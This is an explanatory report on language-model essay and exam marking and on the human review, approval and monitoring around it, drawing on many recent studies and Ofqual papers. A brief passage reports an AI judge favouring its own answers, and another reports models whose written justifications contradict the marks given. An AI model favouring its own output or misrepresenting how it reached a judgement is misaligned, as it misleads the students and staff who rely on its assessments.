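# Human review and mandatory approval in automated assessment

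## What automated assessment is and where people enter it

Automated assessment is the use of software to mark students' work. In its simplest form, the software compares a ticked box with an answer key. Marking gets harder when students write their own answers, such as a short explanation, an essay or a computer program, and most of the debate about human review concerns this kind of work.

In *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trace automated essay scoring to Project Essay Grade, a 1966 program that predicted the mark a person would give an essay from its word count, sentence length and punctuation. Later programs measured many more features. Automated essay scoring is now established in two large tests, the Graduate Record Examination and the TOEFL test of English, according to Williamson in *Principles of AI use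 in marking*, a working paper published in January 2026 by Ofqual, the exams regulator for England. Large language models, the general-purpose text systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals, have made automated scoring available to individual teachers, who can paste an essay and a rubric (the written criteria for marking, which British exam boards call a mark scheme) into a chat window and get a mark back.

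Most such systems keep a "human in the loop", meaning that a person takes some part in producing or checking the marks. The phrase covers both a teacher who rereads every essay and a statistician who looks at a chart once a week.

### One answer, from submission to release

In *Beyond Unit Tests*, Hajizada, Ansari and Di Caro (2026) describe a language-model marker that they used for credit in a university machine-learning course of 24 students. The students submitted notebooks, which are documents that mix code, its output, charts and written explanation. In the paper's running example, a student removes one input from a predictive model, such as the number of bedrooms, retrains the model, and interprets the change in its error.

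Before the student writes the answer, the instructor supplies a reference solution, and a language model drafts a rubric from it. A second pass loosens any criterion that requires exactly what the reference solution did, so that a student who removes a different input for a good reason can still earn the marks. Staff then read and edit the rubric. After the deadline, the model marks linked questions together, because the right answer to the last one depends on what the student chose in the first. It returns a mark, feedback, a confidence label and, where needed, a flag for review. Staff see all this beside the student's work and can change the mark or run the marking again. The student receives no results until the instructor uploads and releases them. The release is an approval gate, a point that a mark cannot pass until an authorised person approves it.

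Other systems bring people in at two further points. Software that learns from examples needs people to mark the examples first. Researchers test many essay markers on the public ASAP collection, which holds between 723 and 1,805 essays for each of its eight questions, and two people marked every essay. After results are released, someone may also have to hear a complaint. Under the procedure in Ofqual's *Background information for reviews of marking and moderation* (2025), an English school can ask the exam board to check the adding-up or review the marking, appeal to the board if it is dissatisfied with the outcome, and finally turn to Ofqual. Ofqual's *Reviews of marking and moderation for GCSE, AS and A level* (2025) reports that, of some 6.5 million grades in summer 2025, 4.6% were challenged and 1.1% were changed.

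### Kinds of machine marker

The simplest machine marker applies fixed rules. If the answer to a chemistry question is "oxygen", the software awards one mark to everyone who wrote "oxygen" and none to anyone else. All the human judgement goes into writing the rule, because examiners must decide in advance which misspellings to accept and whether the chemical symbol counts.

To build a feature-based marker, designers choose measurable properties of a text, sometimes more than a thousand, and a statistical procedure finds the combination that best reproduces the marks people gave to a training set of answers. Human judgement enters through those marks and through the choice of features. Whether to include length is an awkward choice, because counting words often brings the machine marks closer to the human ones, even though an essay is not better just for being long.

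Neural networks do not need the hand-chosen features. A developer can train a network from scratch on marked answers, or fine-tune one by taking a language model already trained on a large body of text and training it further on marked answers. People then influence the result only through the marks they supplied, which include their prejudices, and even experts cannot readily explain why an essay got a particular mark. These models still have an advantage over general language models when marked answers are plentiful. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (Uto, 2026) cites studies from 2023 to 2025 in which they tended to match human marks better.

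A general language model with a rubric in its prompt needs no training set, though a user may add a few marked examples. People's judgement enters through the rubric and the wording of the prompt. Williamson points out that giving the model a rubric does not build that rubric into the model. The approach is appealing because one system can mark any question. It is especially appealing in England, where exam boards write new questions for each session and almost never try them out beforehand, so there are no marked answers to train on.

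The kinds also differ in how consistently they mark. Fixed rules, feature-based models and networks trained from scratch give the same answer the same mark every time, but language models may not, and a fine-tuned one is only somewhat steadier than a prompted one. Language models choose words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Even at temperature zero, a hosted model's marks can vary. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) explains that this happens because providers process requests in batches and route them through different parts of the model.

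How much this variation matters seems to depend on what one counts. Hajizada and colleagues marked the same 23 homeworks five times with each of four OpenAI models from 2025. GPT-4.1, which accepts a temperature of zero, gave 65.2% of students an identical total in all five runs, and no total moved by more than one point. GPT-5, which does not accept a temperature below 1, gave only 13.0% an identical total, and the widest spread for one student was five points. Individual judgements look steadier. *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026) reports that repeated calls to the same model agreed at 0.886 to 0.969, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A homework total adds up many small judgements, so a change in any of them can shift it, which probably explains most of the difference. The models in the 2026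 paper agreed with human markers at only 0.56 to 0.75, so many of the judgements they repeated were wrong by the human standard.

### How people mark, and who checks them

Human marking is also an industrial process. In summer 2025, more than 1.3 million students in England produced over 17 million exam scripts, and exam boards filled about 73,000 examiner contracts to mark them, according to Ofqual's delivery report for that year. Ofqual's *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026) describes the routine for these exams, which pupils in England usually sit at 16 and 18. Most examiners are current or former teachers, and they do not know whose work they are marking. They train on the mark scheme and must mark a sample of real answers to the required standard before they mark live work. They typically mark single questions rather than whole papers. Schools Week's *Inside the exams factory*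 explains that this reduces the halo effect, in which a good answer to one question influences how the marker judges the next.

Checking continues while examiners work. Senior examiners choose some answers in advance and agree a "definitive" mark for each. The marking software adds these seeded scripts to an examiner's queue unannounced, typically at a rate of about 5%, according to *Marking consistency metrics* by Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira. Examiners whose marks differ too much from the definitive ones have to stop, and may need retraining before starting again. For long essays, the exam board AQA instead uses double marking, in which two examiners mark the same answer. When neither examiner sees the other's mark, some boards award the higher mark unless the gap is too wide, while others always pair the examiner with a senior colleague whose mark stands. For coursework marked by teachers,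 the board re-marks a sample and adjusts the school's marks if they are too generous or too harsh.

Many answers have no single correct mark. Some mark schemes name one right answer, while others list points that earn credit. Essays are usually marked with a levels-based scheme, which describes several standards of work. The examiner picks the level that fits best, then a mark within it. Two competent examiners can give the same essay different marks, so boards set a tolerance that defines when a mark is too far off. Tes, the education magazine, gives the example of a 20-mark question on which 13, 14, 15 and 16 all count as correct and 12 does not.

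The effect on grades is large in some subjects. Rhead and colleagues used 16.4 million pairs of marks, mostly from seeded scripts in the summer 2017 exams, to estimate the probability that a candidate would receive the grade that the definitive marks imply. It ranged from 0.96 in one mathematics qualification to 0.52 in one combining English language and literature. The probability of receiving a grade within one of the definitive grade was above 0.95 in every qualification. Their test is strict because it counts every other legitimate mark as a miss. Still, developers train and judge machine markers against marks like these.

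The type of question also determines when expertise is needed. For a one-word answer, nearly all of it is needed to write the question and mark scheme, which leave the marker little to decide. For an essay, much of the judgement happens during marking. Careful review of a rubric can therefore make machine marking of one-word answers quite safe, but it does much less for essays.

### Measuring agreement

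Suppose a teacher and two machine markers, A and B, each mark the same ten answers out of 2.

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Machine A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Machine B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Percentage agreement is the share of answers on which two markers give exactly the same mark. Both machines match the teacher on seven of the ten answers, so both reach 70%.

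Some of those matches would happen by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this. The teacher gave three 0s, four 1s and three 2s, and each machine gave two 0s, five 1s and three 2s. If the two sets of marks were unrelated, they would still match with probability 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.35. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. For both machines, it is (0.70 − 0.35) / (1 − 0.35) = 0.54.

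Yet machine B is plainly worse, because it gave full marks to an answer worth nothing and no marks to an answer worth full marks. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), the usual measure in essay marking, weights each disagreement by the square of its size. *Get It Scored Using AutoSAS* (2020) gives the weight for a pair of marks i and j as (i − j)² / (N − 1)², where N is the number of possible marks. With three possible marks, a gap of one weighs ¼ and a gap of two weighs 1. QWK is 1 minus the ratio of the total weight of the observed disagreements to the total weight expected by chance. Here, chance would produce a gap of one on 5 answers and a gap of two on 1.5 answers, for a total weight of 5 × ¼ + 1.5 = 2.75. Machine A has three gaps of one, weighing 0.75, so its QWK is 1 − 0.75/2.75 = 0.73. Machine B has one gap of one and two gaps of two, weighing 2.25, so its QWK is 0.18.

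*Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026) uses the conventional scale, on which a QWK of 0.73 is "substantial" agreement and 0.18 is "poor". But QWK also depends on how widely the marks spread and how many points the scale has, so values from different exams are not directly comparable. Many studies instead report correlation, which is a weaker test because a machine that scores every essay two marks too low still correlates perfectly with the teacher. Li and colleagues recorded a QWK for 38 studies of language-model essay marking. The values ranged from 0.00 to 0.97, and they declined to compute an average because the studies reported their results so inconsistently.

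Even a perfect machine would not reach a QWK of 1. Uto treats each human mark as a true mark plus random error and shows that the highest QWK any machine can reach is roughly the square root of the human marks' reliability, which is the share of their variation that comes from real differences between essays. For the ASAP essays, this ceiling averages 0.926, while the QWK between two human markers is 0.754. For ELLIPSE, a collection of essays by learners of English, the figures are 0.816 and 0.501. A machine can therefore agree with the average of two people better than they agree with each other, simply because averaging removes some of the error. Developers' claims that their system has beaten human agreement have sometimes shown little more than this averaging effect.

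### Validity and stakes

High agreement with human markers does not make a marking system valid. Validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support how people interpret and use a mark, for instance as a sign that a student can build an argument. Agreement shows only that the machine predicts the marks a human would give, which it may do by measuring the wrong things. If stronger students write longer essays, a program that mostly counts words will agree well with examiners until students learn to pad their essays. *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems* (2020) found a similar weakness in the essay-marking programs of its day, which still gave high marks after researchers altered as much as a quarter of a response. The human marks may also be biased, and good average agreement can hide a group of students whom the machine consistently undermarks.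 Evidence for validity therefore has to include what the machine responds to, how it treats different groups, and how students and teachers change their behaviour once they know about it.

Automated marking needs more evidence to support it when the stakes are higher. A wrong mark on a weekly practice quiz does little harm, and the student can question it in the next lesson, whereas a high-stakes assessment affects qualifications, admission, progression or employment. A machine mark used alone also needs far stronger evidence than one used only to check an examiner's mark. Ofqual does not currently allow AI to be the sole marker in the qualifications it regulates.

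### Reviewing, approving and monitoring

Reviewing a mark means reading the student's work against the rubric, judging whether the machine mark is right, and keeping or changing it. Approving a mark means that an authorised person lets it through and takes responsibility for it. In many systems, that person could approve a whole class's marks with one click, without reading any of the work. Williamson cites a legal argument that in such a case the machine has made the decision, regardless of the formal procedure. The instructors in the machine-learning course reviewed every mark before they approved and released any.

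In monitoring, someone watches the distribution of marks, the results on seeded scripts or the gaps between groups of students, and intervenes in the system instead of changing a single mark. This can reveal a slow drift towards generous marking that no reviewer would notice reading one script at a time, but it can completely miss an individual student's wrong mark. Williamson leaves open whether statistical monitoring by experts counts as human review at all.

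Human examiners in England are mostly monitored through quality checks, so a second person is unlikely to look at any given mark unless a check selects it or the school complains. A rule that someone must review and approve every machine mark would therefore require more checking than most human marks now receive.

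## The errors a human reviewer has to catch

A reviewer of a machine-marked script usually sees the student's work, the rubric, the mark and a short written justification. With these, a careful reviewer can catch some errors, such as a valid step in a proof that the machine missed. Other errors can't be detected from a single script. A machine may mark the whole class slightly low, give the same essay a different mark an hour later, or mark speakers of one language more leniently than speakers of another, and each mark can still look reasonable. To find these errors, someone has to compare many scripts or have the machine mark the same script again.

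### Wrong marks on single scripts

Long chains of reasoning cause many of the errors that a reader can see. *When LLMs Help* (Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examined 30 students' answers to a hard proof question in a university computer science course. The question had five parts that built on one another. A graduate teaching assistant, an undergraduate assistant and o3-mini, a small OpenAI model from early 2025, each marked every answer against the rubric. The graduate assistant and the model agreed on all 30 answers to the first part but on only 10 answers to the last part, where the two human markers agreed on 28.

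The model often found real mistakes but treated them as more serious than the assistants did. It also took marks off students who skipped steps that the course allowed them to skip, and sometimes penalised a proof for taking a different route from the instructor's. A reviewer who knows the course can catch these errors, but only by following the argument through the earlier parts.

Stronger models also do worse on harder questions. Alonso-Carracedo, Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues (2026), in *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models*, gave four models 1,200 short answers from an operating systems exam to grade. Agreement with the instructors fell as the questions moved from commands that display information to commands that manage running processes. Marks from the best model, Gemini 3.0 Pro with a full rubric, correlated at 0.888 with the human marks, compared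 with 0.949 between the instructors.

Handwritten exams can lead to additional grading errors. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (AlGhamdi, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to mark 60 handwritten computer graphics exams in a mix of Arabic and English. On the 20 papers that the lecturer also marked, the model's marks had a 0.97 correlation with the lecturer's, but drawings were clearly the weakest item. The model sometimes gave credit for the right keywords when the answer didn't show understanding, misread which option a student had chosen after a correction, or looked at the wrong part of a diagram.

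AI marks for essays can be close to human marks on average but far off for individual essays. In *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026) had two ChatGPT models, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant, mark 50 first-year bioscience essays under four prompting conditions. The average overall AI mark was always within 7.3 marks out of 100 of the human average, but marks for individual essays ranged from 24 below the human mark to 21 above it. Only one person had marked each essay, so some of these differences must be due to human error. The 40-mark gap reported in Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026) was for one of seven criteria, not for a whole essay.

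### Harshness and leniency across a whole class

Suppose a machine marks eight essays, each out of 10, and every mark is exactly half a mark too low. A teacher then marks the same essays without seeing the machine's marks. The teacher is right on average but, like any marker, can be up to half a mark too high or too low on each essay.

| Essay | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
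| Fair mark | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 6.0 |
| Machine | 3.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| Teacher | 4.5 | 4.5 | 5 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 7 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 6.0 |

In a real class nobody knows the first row. A reviewer who opens essay 6 sees a machine mark of 6.5, thinks the essay might be worth 7, and approves 6.5 because two good teachers could easily differ by that much. The same reasoning applies to every other essay, and on three of the eight the teacher and the machine agree exactly. Comparing the averages, 6.0 and 5.5, reveals the half-mark gap immediately, and in a class of 200 with similar scatter it would give the gap to within a tenth of a mark. If the pass mark is 5, the third student fails because of this gap. The comparison needs human marks for the same essays, not last year's average, because this year's class may be weaker.

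Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026), in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, found a bias of this kind in a computer vision exam that 570 students took. Two people had independently marked every script, and their totals differed by an average of 2.61 marks out of 35. Claude Opus 5, given a neutral prompt, differed from the average of the two human totals by 3.54 marks. Its totals were 3.24 marks too low on average, so nearly all its error came from marking too harshly. A reviewer used to gaps of two or three marks between colleagues would have little reason to question any one of those totals. Not every model had this bias, as Gemini 3 Flash differed from the human average by only 1.64 marks and was neither harsh nor lenient overall.

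A few words in the prompt could cause much larger errors. The researchers added a short preamble, which an instructor might well write, telling the model to award the minimum defensible mark for flawed work and never to give partial credit if the code did not run. The preamble raised the average error above 8 marks for 14 of 17 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. Three of them gave nearly every student zero. The instructions caused the errors rather than the tone, since replacing "harsh" with "fair" while keeping both instructions helped very little.

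Any reviewer would notice a class full of zeros, but Claude Opus 5's errors are harder to catch because the same harsh preamble lowered its totals to about 5 marks below what they should have been, which was still plausible. On a second exam, in machine learning, with 1,038 students, the preamble made ten of the 17 open-weight models less accurate and seven more accurate. Those seven had been too generous, and the added severity happened to offset this. Further training on about 3,900 human-marked answers from the two exams made five small models at least as good as a human marker and almost unaffected by the harsh wording.

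*LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (Sapkota and Murshed, 2026) compared two grading prompts on 28 discrete mathematics exams, using six versions of Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude. The stricter prompt demanded explicit evidence and complete justification, while the more generous one allowed credit for valid ideas in imperfect form. All six models had a lower average error in the total mark with the generous prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro's error fell from 12.66 marks to 8.00, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 18.39 to 13.75. These errors are still large, since the human totals spanned only about 30 marks. No model gave exactly the human mark on more than 22% of answers.

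Correcting the average also did not put the students in the right order. Gemini's correlation with the human totals fell from 0.58 to 0.34 under the generous prompt, although with 28 scripts the drop may be due to chance. Alonso-Carracedo and colleagues explain that the two errors need different remedies. If a machine gives everyone 0.3 too little, an exam office can add 0.3 to every mark. If it ranks a weak answer above a strong one, adding the same amount to every mark will not correct the order, so someone has to read the answers.

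### Why some studies find harshness and others leniency

Differences in task, prompt and model explain most of the apparent conflict between published results on whether language models mark too harshly.

| Study | Work marked | Model and conditions | Average machine mark minus human mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlGhamdi | Graphics exam, 20 marks | Claude Opus 4.6, with rubric | +0.68 |
| Alonso-Carracedo and colleagues | Linux questions, 0.25 to 1.25 marks each | Claude Opus 4.6, no rubric | −0.07 |
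| Alonso-Carracedo and colleagues | The same questions | Claude Opus 4.6, with rubric | −0.04 |
| Habibullah and colleagues | Computer vision exam, 35 marks | GPT-5.5, neutral prompt | −1.65 |
| Habibullah and colleagues | The same exam | GPT-5.5, lenient prompt | +1.13 |
| Habibullah and colleagues | Machine learning exam, about 65 marks | GPT-5.5, neutral prompt | +1.23 |
| Kay and colleagues | Bioscience essays, 100 marks | GPT-5.1 Instant, essays in separate chats | −3.6 |
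| Kay and colleagues | The same essays | GPT-5.1 Instant, all essays in one chat | +7.3 |

Claude Opus 4.6 was lenient on one exam and harsh on another, and GPT-5.5 did the same on two exams at the same university. This is partly due to the instructions the models received. The Linux prompt told the model to be rigorous and penalise omissions, and the rubric softened this by listing alternative answers and the deduction for each common mistake. Small differences per question also add up. Without the rubric, GLM 5, the harshest of the four models, failed 52.9% of the students, while the instructors failed 42.5%.

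The strength of the class also matters, because many models give marks too close to the middle. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. All three marked the weakest work too high and the strongest too low. The University of Cambridge's summary of the study, *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (2026), reports that the models matched the human degree class only about half the time. In the bioscience study, the machine would typically give about 16 marks more than the human marker to an essay the human put at 50, and about 13 fewer to one at 80. The same machine will therefore seem lenient in a weak class and harsh in a strong one. In a mixed class, the two errors can cancel out and leave the average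 correct, so a reviewer who checks averages should also check the spread of marks.

Averaging the marks of three models did not remove the squeeze, because all three shared it. For the same reason, agreement between models is weak evidence that a mark is right. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, on diagnosing what had gone wrong in pupils' mathematics tutoring sessions. Their agreement with the human consensus, measured by kappa, was between 0.524 and 0.597, about the same as the 0.588 between the two human raters before they conferred. The models agreed with one another far more closely.

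Models can also rank essays equally well while applying very different standards. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found two models that correlated equally well with human marks but differed in severity by up to 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays. The usual agreement figures can fail to show this difference. In *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra marked laboratory protocols written by AI systems, and their marks were within one level of each other 99.95% of the time. Yet Claude was more generous to all nine systems, and most generous to its own answers.

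### A different mark on a second run

A reviewer sees one mark and cannot tell whether the machine would give it again. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* reports a test in which DeepSeek-V3.2 marked 60 essay scripts six times each at temperature zero. No script received the same total every time, and some totals varied by as much as 15 marks out of 100. On shorter physics questions, the marks hardly changed.

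A high reliability coefficient can hide changes in a model's marks from one run to the next. *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026) describes a test in which three models each marked 996 short answers three times. The GPT model had a reliability of 0.935 out of 1, yet its runs matched exactly only 36.1% of the time. The coefficient is high when good answers stay well above poor ones. A typical change of a quarter of a point on a four-point scale barely affects that order, but it can decide the result for a student just below a grade boundary.

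Averaging the marks from several machine runs makes the result more consistent but does not make it correct. In the physics study, repeated runs ranked the essays in a similar order (correlation about 0.85), but their rankings barely correlated with the human ranking (about 0.1).

The model may also change during a school year. *LLM Judges as Raters* reports that moving to a newer version of the same model shifted marks by up to 13% of the scale. In that study, having the model mark the same 20 essays again after each change caught four of the five known shifts. A reviewer looking at new scripts would have had nothing to compare them with.

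### Marks that depend on earlier scripts

Teachers who use a chat window often paste in one script after another, so the earlier scripts and marks stay in the model's input. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this in *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading*, using 50 reading reports from a graduate software engineering course. Grok 4.1 Fast marked every report in isolation, then in one continuous session in alphabetical order, and then in another in reverse order. The researchers ran each version three times and averaged the results.

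Both continuous sessions produced significantly different marks from isolated marking. Reversing the order did not significantly change the general level of the marks, but it did change the students' ranking, which therefore depended partly on their file names. The consistency of the ranking between the two orders was 0.532, whereas it had never fallen below 0.67 across repeated isolated runs.

Isolated marking also seemed better at finding the reports the teaching assistants had rated lowest. It put 41.67% of them in its bottom fifth, compared with 33.33% and 25.00% for the two sessions. These percentages probably represent five, four and three reports out of 12, so they are only weak evidence.

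The bioscience essays show the same effect more strongly. When all the essays shared one chat, GPT-5.1 Instant went from 3.6 marks below the human average to 7.3 above it, and its marks clustered even more towards the middle. Kay and colleagues suspect that marks drifted upward as the chat grew longer, but they did not analyse the order of the marks. Opening a new session for every script avoids the problem and takes little effort. A reviewer who sees only the final mark cannot tell whether each script had its own session.

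### Worse marking for some groups

Gayed (2026), in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, used a version of Google's Gemma 3, further trained on 480 marked essays, to score 12,100 essays from the TOEFL English test by writers with 11 different first languages. The test's own marking sorts the essays into low, medium and high bands. Within every band, the model gave higher marks to writers with European first languages than to writers with East Asian ones. The bands are coarse, so part of the gap could reflect real differences within a band, but its consistent direction is a warning that anyone using such a system should follow up.

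Such a bias could enter through style. Corsi and colleagues measured 33 features of each psychology assignment, such as vocabulary variety and sentence complexity, and found that the machine marks followed these features more closely than the human marks did. Style can also reveal a student's background. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier research in which language models picked up demographic cues from the writing alone.

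Machine bias against a group of students is perhaps the hardest error for a reviewer to see. Anonymous marking, which protects students from human prejudice, also hides which group each script belongs to. Someone with access to student records has to compare the marks of different groups. They also need trustworthy human marks for the same work to tell bias from a real difference in attainment.

### What a written justification can hide

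Most language-model markers explain their marks in fluent prose, but the explanation does not always show how the model reached the mark. Habibullah and colleagues found that, under the harsh preamble, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B gave 437 students zero on the first question. In 20% of those cases, its justification listed credit that the student had earned. For a related model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, the figure was 43%. One student received all 12 marks from both human markers but 0 from the model, whose explanation praised most of the work and listed credit adding up to 10.

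A reviewer who reads the prose can catch a contradiction like that, and so can a simple program that adds up the listed credit. An error is harder to catch when the mark and the prose agree. A language model writes its output piece by piece, and each piece depends only on the text before it. The prompt in the Linux study asked for the mark before the justification, so the justification cannot have influenced the mark unless the model had already reasoned in a hidden passage. Asking for the reasoning first lets the mark depend on it, but the reasoning may still omit other influences on the mark, such as the student's vocabulary or the previous script in the chat.

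A mark can also be wrong even when the comments are accurate. AlGhamdi judged 92.8% of Claude's comments on lost marks to be correct, but the model was too generous overall in that exam. In the proof course, the model often described a real mistake and then deducted too much for it. A reviewer who checks only whether the comments are true would approve those marks.

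## Ways of combining machine marks and human marks

How many of these errors people catch depends partly on when they see the machine's mark and how many scripts they see. In the working paper for Ofqual, Williamson compares five arrangements. The comparison draws on 2025 guidelines from the International Test Commission and the Association of Test Publishers, which list arrangements ranging from fully automated to fully human marking, and on a 2012 framework by Williamson (a different author), Xi and Breyer, which gives more detail on exams where every response gets both a machine mark and a human mark.

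| Arrangement | What the person receives | Whose mark stands |
|---|---|---|
| Sample check | A sample of the machine-marked responses | The machine's, unless the check leads to a change |
| Full review | Every response, with its machine mark | The reviewer's |
| Parallel marking | Every response, without its machine mark | The person's or a combination of the two, with another person settling large differences |
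| Routing | Only the responses that a rule selects | The person's for those responses, the machine's for the rest |
| Split criteria | Every response, but only some of the criteria | Both, added together |

### Where each arrangement breaks

Having people check only a sample of machine marks is cheap, but most students then get a mark that no person has looked at. Williamson notes that experts do not yet agree on how much evidence an exam body needs before it can rely on such marks. Someone also has to check the reviewers' work, because checking a sample will not reveal errors if the reviewers approve every mark they see.

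Full review may be less safe than it looks. Although a person sees every script, Williamson warns that reviewers may drift towards the machine's mark or approve it uncritically, and expects full review to save no effort. When a reviewer disagrees with the machine, Williamson would have a second marker look at the response. That is practical for an exam board, but a teacher working alone often has nobody to ask. Full review does give developers a complete record of where people disagreed with the machine, which they can use to improve it.

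In parallel marking, the person never sees the machine's mark, so it cannot influence them. The drawback is cost, because a person still has to mark every response in full. Parallel marking can save money when the machine replaces one of two people who used to mark each essay. If only one person marked each essay before, adding a machine saves nothing, but it provides a check on that person's work.

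With routing, a person may mark one student's essay while software marks another's that is equally good. This hardly matters when a question has one right answer. On an essay, the person and the machine will in practice apply slightly different criteria, so Williamson asks for evidence that routing has not made the exam less fair. A routing rule can also miss the responses that the machine marks badly, or send one group's work to people more often than another's. Many rules rely on the machine's confidence estimate, which does not always predict whether its mark is right.

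The marking criteria can be split, so that software marks spelling and grammar, for instance, and a person marks the argument. But the criteria overlap. A clearly written essay may earn credit from the machine for its sentences and again from the person, who finds the argument easy to follow. Williamson calls this double-crediting. Each criterion also gets only one mark, so there is no second mark to check it against.

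Williamson describes another hybrid for short answers. A person marks some answers, and the software gives the same mark to any new answer that matches one of them. This has worked very well where marks depend on whether the student mentions specific concepts, but if the person marks an answer carelessly, the software repeats that mark on every matching answer.

### Settling a difference between two marks

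Parallel marking needs a rule for what happens when the two marks differ. Under the 2012 framework, a response goes to a second person when the gap is too large. A full procedure also has to cover what happens next, and the details vary between exams.

1. A person marks the essay without seeing the machine mark, and the machine marks it without the human mark in its input.
2. If the gap between the marks is within the tolerance, the procedure ends. The final mark is the average of the two if the machine mark counts, or the person's mark if the machine mark is only a check.
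3. If the gap is larger, the exam office sets the machine mark aside and gives the essay to a second person, who sees neither earlier mark.
4. If the two human marks are within the tolerance, their average is final.
5. If they are not, a senior examiner marks the essay, and that mark is final.

Suppose an exam marks essays out of 20 and sets the tolerance at two marks.

| Essay | First person | Machine | Gap | Second person | Senior examiner | Final mark if the machine mark counts | Final mark if it only checks |
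|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 13 | 1 | – | – | 13.5 | 14 |
| B | 9 | 11 | 2 | – | – | 10 | 9 |
| C | 15 | 10 | 5 | 14 | – | 14.5 | 14.5 |
| D | 6 | 12 | 6 | 11 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

On essay C, the machine was probably wrong, and it took one extra marking to find out. On essay D, the first person seems to have been far too harsh, and nobody would have noticed without the machine mark. A tolerance of one mark would have sent essay B to a second person as well. Exam boards have to weigh that extra work against the errors it would catch. Even the smallest tolerance doesn't help when the person and the machine make the same mistake. If both give 12 to an essay that deserves 15, the procedure ends at step 2.

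If the pass mark is 10, the student who wrote Essay B passes when the machine mark counts and fails when it is only a check. The 2012 framework describes two ways of counting the machine mark. The exam can give the two marks equal weight, as in the table, or it can build a composite, in which a statistical procedure treats the human mark as one more measurement of the essay and sets the weight of each mark.

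When the machine mark counts towards the final mark, its bias affects the results. If the machine mark is always one mark too low, equal weighting takes half a mark from every student whose essay stops at step 2. When the machine mark is only used as a check, those students lose nothing directly. But the low machine mark widens the gap for a generous examiner and narrows it for a harsh one, so the second person will see more of the generously marked essays and will mostly lower their marks. For a similar reason, Williamson wants exam boards to monitor whether large gaps are more common for some groups of students.

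Exam boards also need to justify the tolerance separately, rather than reuse the gap they already know to expect between two examiners' marks. ETS, the American testing organisation, cautioned in marking guidelines published in 2022 that a gap between a human and a machine is not equivalent to one between two people. Two people differ because of their individual habits of judgement, but a gap between a person and a machine can also include a systematic difference between human and machine marking.

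In several large American tests, the machine mark counts towards the score. ACT, which runs a college admission test, has used its engine for one of the two marks on each essay in its international programme since October 2022. It extended this to its district, state and national digital programmes during 2023 (Wood, Nam and Li, 2026, *CRASE5 for ACT Writing Technical Report*). ETS has long used its e-rater program alongside human markers in the Graduate Record Examination and TOEFL.

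England is more likely to begin by using machine marks only to check examiners' marks. Ofqual (2026) describes AI as promising for quality assurance and for training markers, but "nowhere near ready" to take over high-stakes marking. A machine could check every script an examiner marks, whereas seeded scripts test only a small part of the examiner's work. A single large gap between the two marks could mean that either mark is wrong. If an examiner consistently marks higher than the machine while colleagues do not, the examiner has probably become too generous. Williamson suggests that the board could then respond with more training instead of just re-marking the scripts.

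### What a sample check can find

Suppose a share p of the machine marks are wrong and a reviewer checks n marks chosen at random from a large batch. The chance that the sample contains at least one wrong mark is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If 2% of the marks are wrong and the reviewer checks 50, that chance is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Raising it to 95% takes about 150 marks. In general, the sample needed for a 95% chance is roughly 3 divided by the error rate.

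This assumes that the reviewer recognises every wrong mark. A reviewer who recognises only half of them has a 39% chance of finding an error among the 50.

Rules for sample checks often specify a percentage, but in a large batch the chance of finding an error depends on the number of marks checked. A 10% sample of 750,000 essays is 75,000, enough to reveal even very rare faults. In a class of 30, it is three essays, so if one essay has a wrong mark, the teacher has only a 10% chance of picking it. A teacher with one class would do better to read every essay, or at least those near a grade boundary.

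The sample must also be random to show how often the machine is wrong, because reviewers who see only the responses it flagged learn nothing about the rest.

If reviewers check 50 marks and find one error, correcting it leaves any errors in the unchecked marks in place. The overall error rate also remains very uncertain. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05% to nearly 11%, so a batch of 10,000 could contain anywhere from five wrong marks to more than 1,000.

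Which essays to re-mark depends on whether anyone can explain the error. If the software ignored everything after the first page, for example, the exam body can find the longer essays and re-mark only those. If nobody can explain the error, nobody can tell which other essays it affected, and Williamson asks whether people would then have to re-mark every response. Even a limited re-mark creates some unfairness, because people will have marked some students' essays and the machine the rest.

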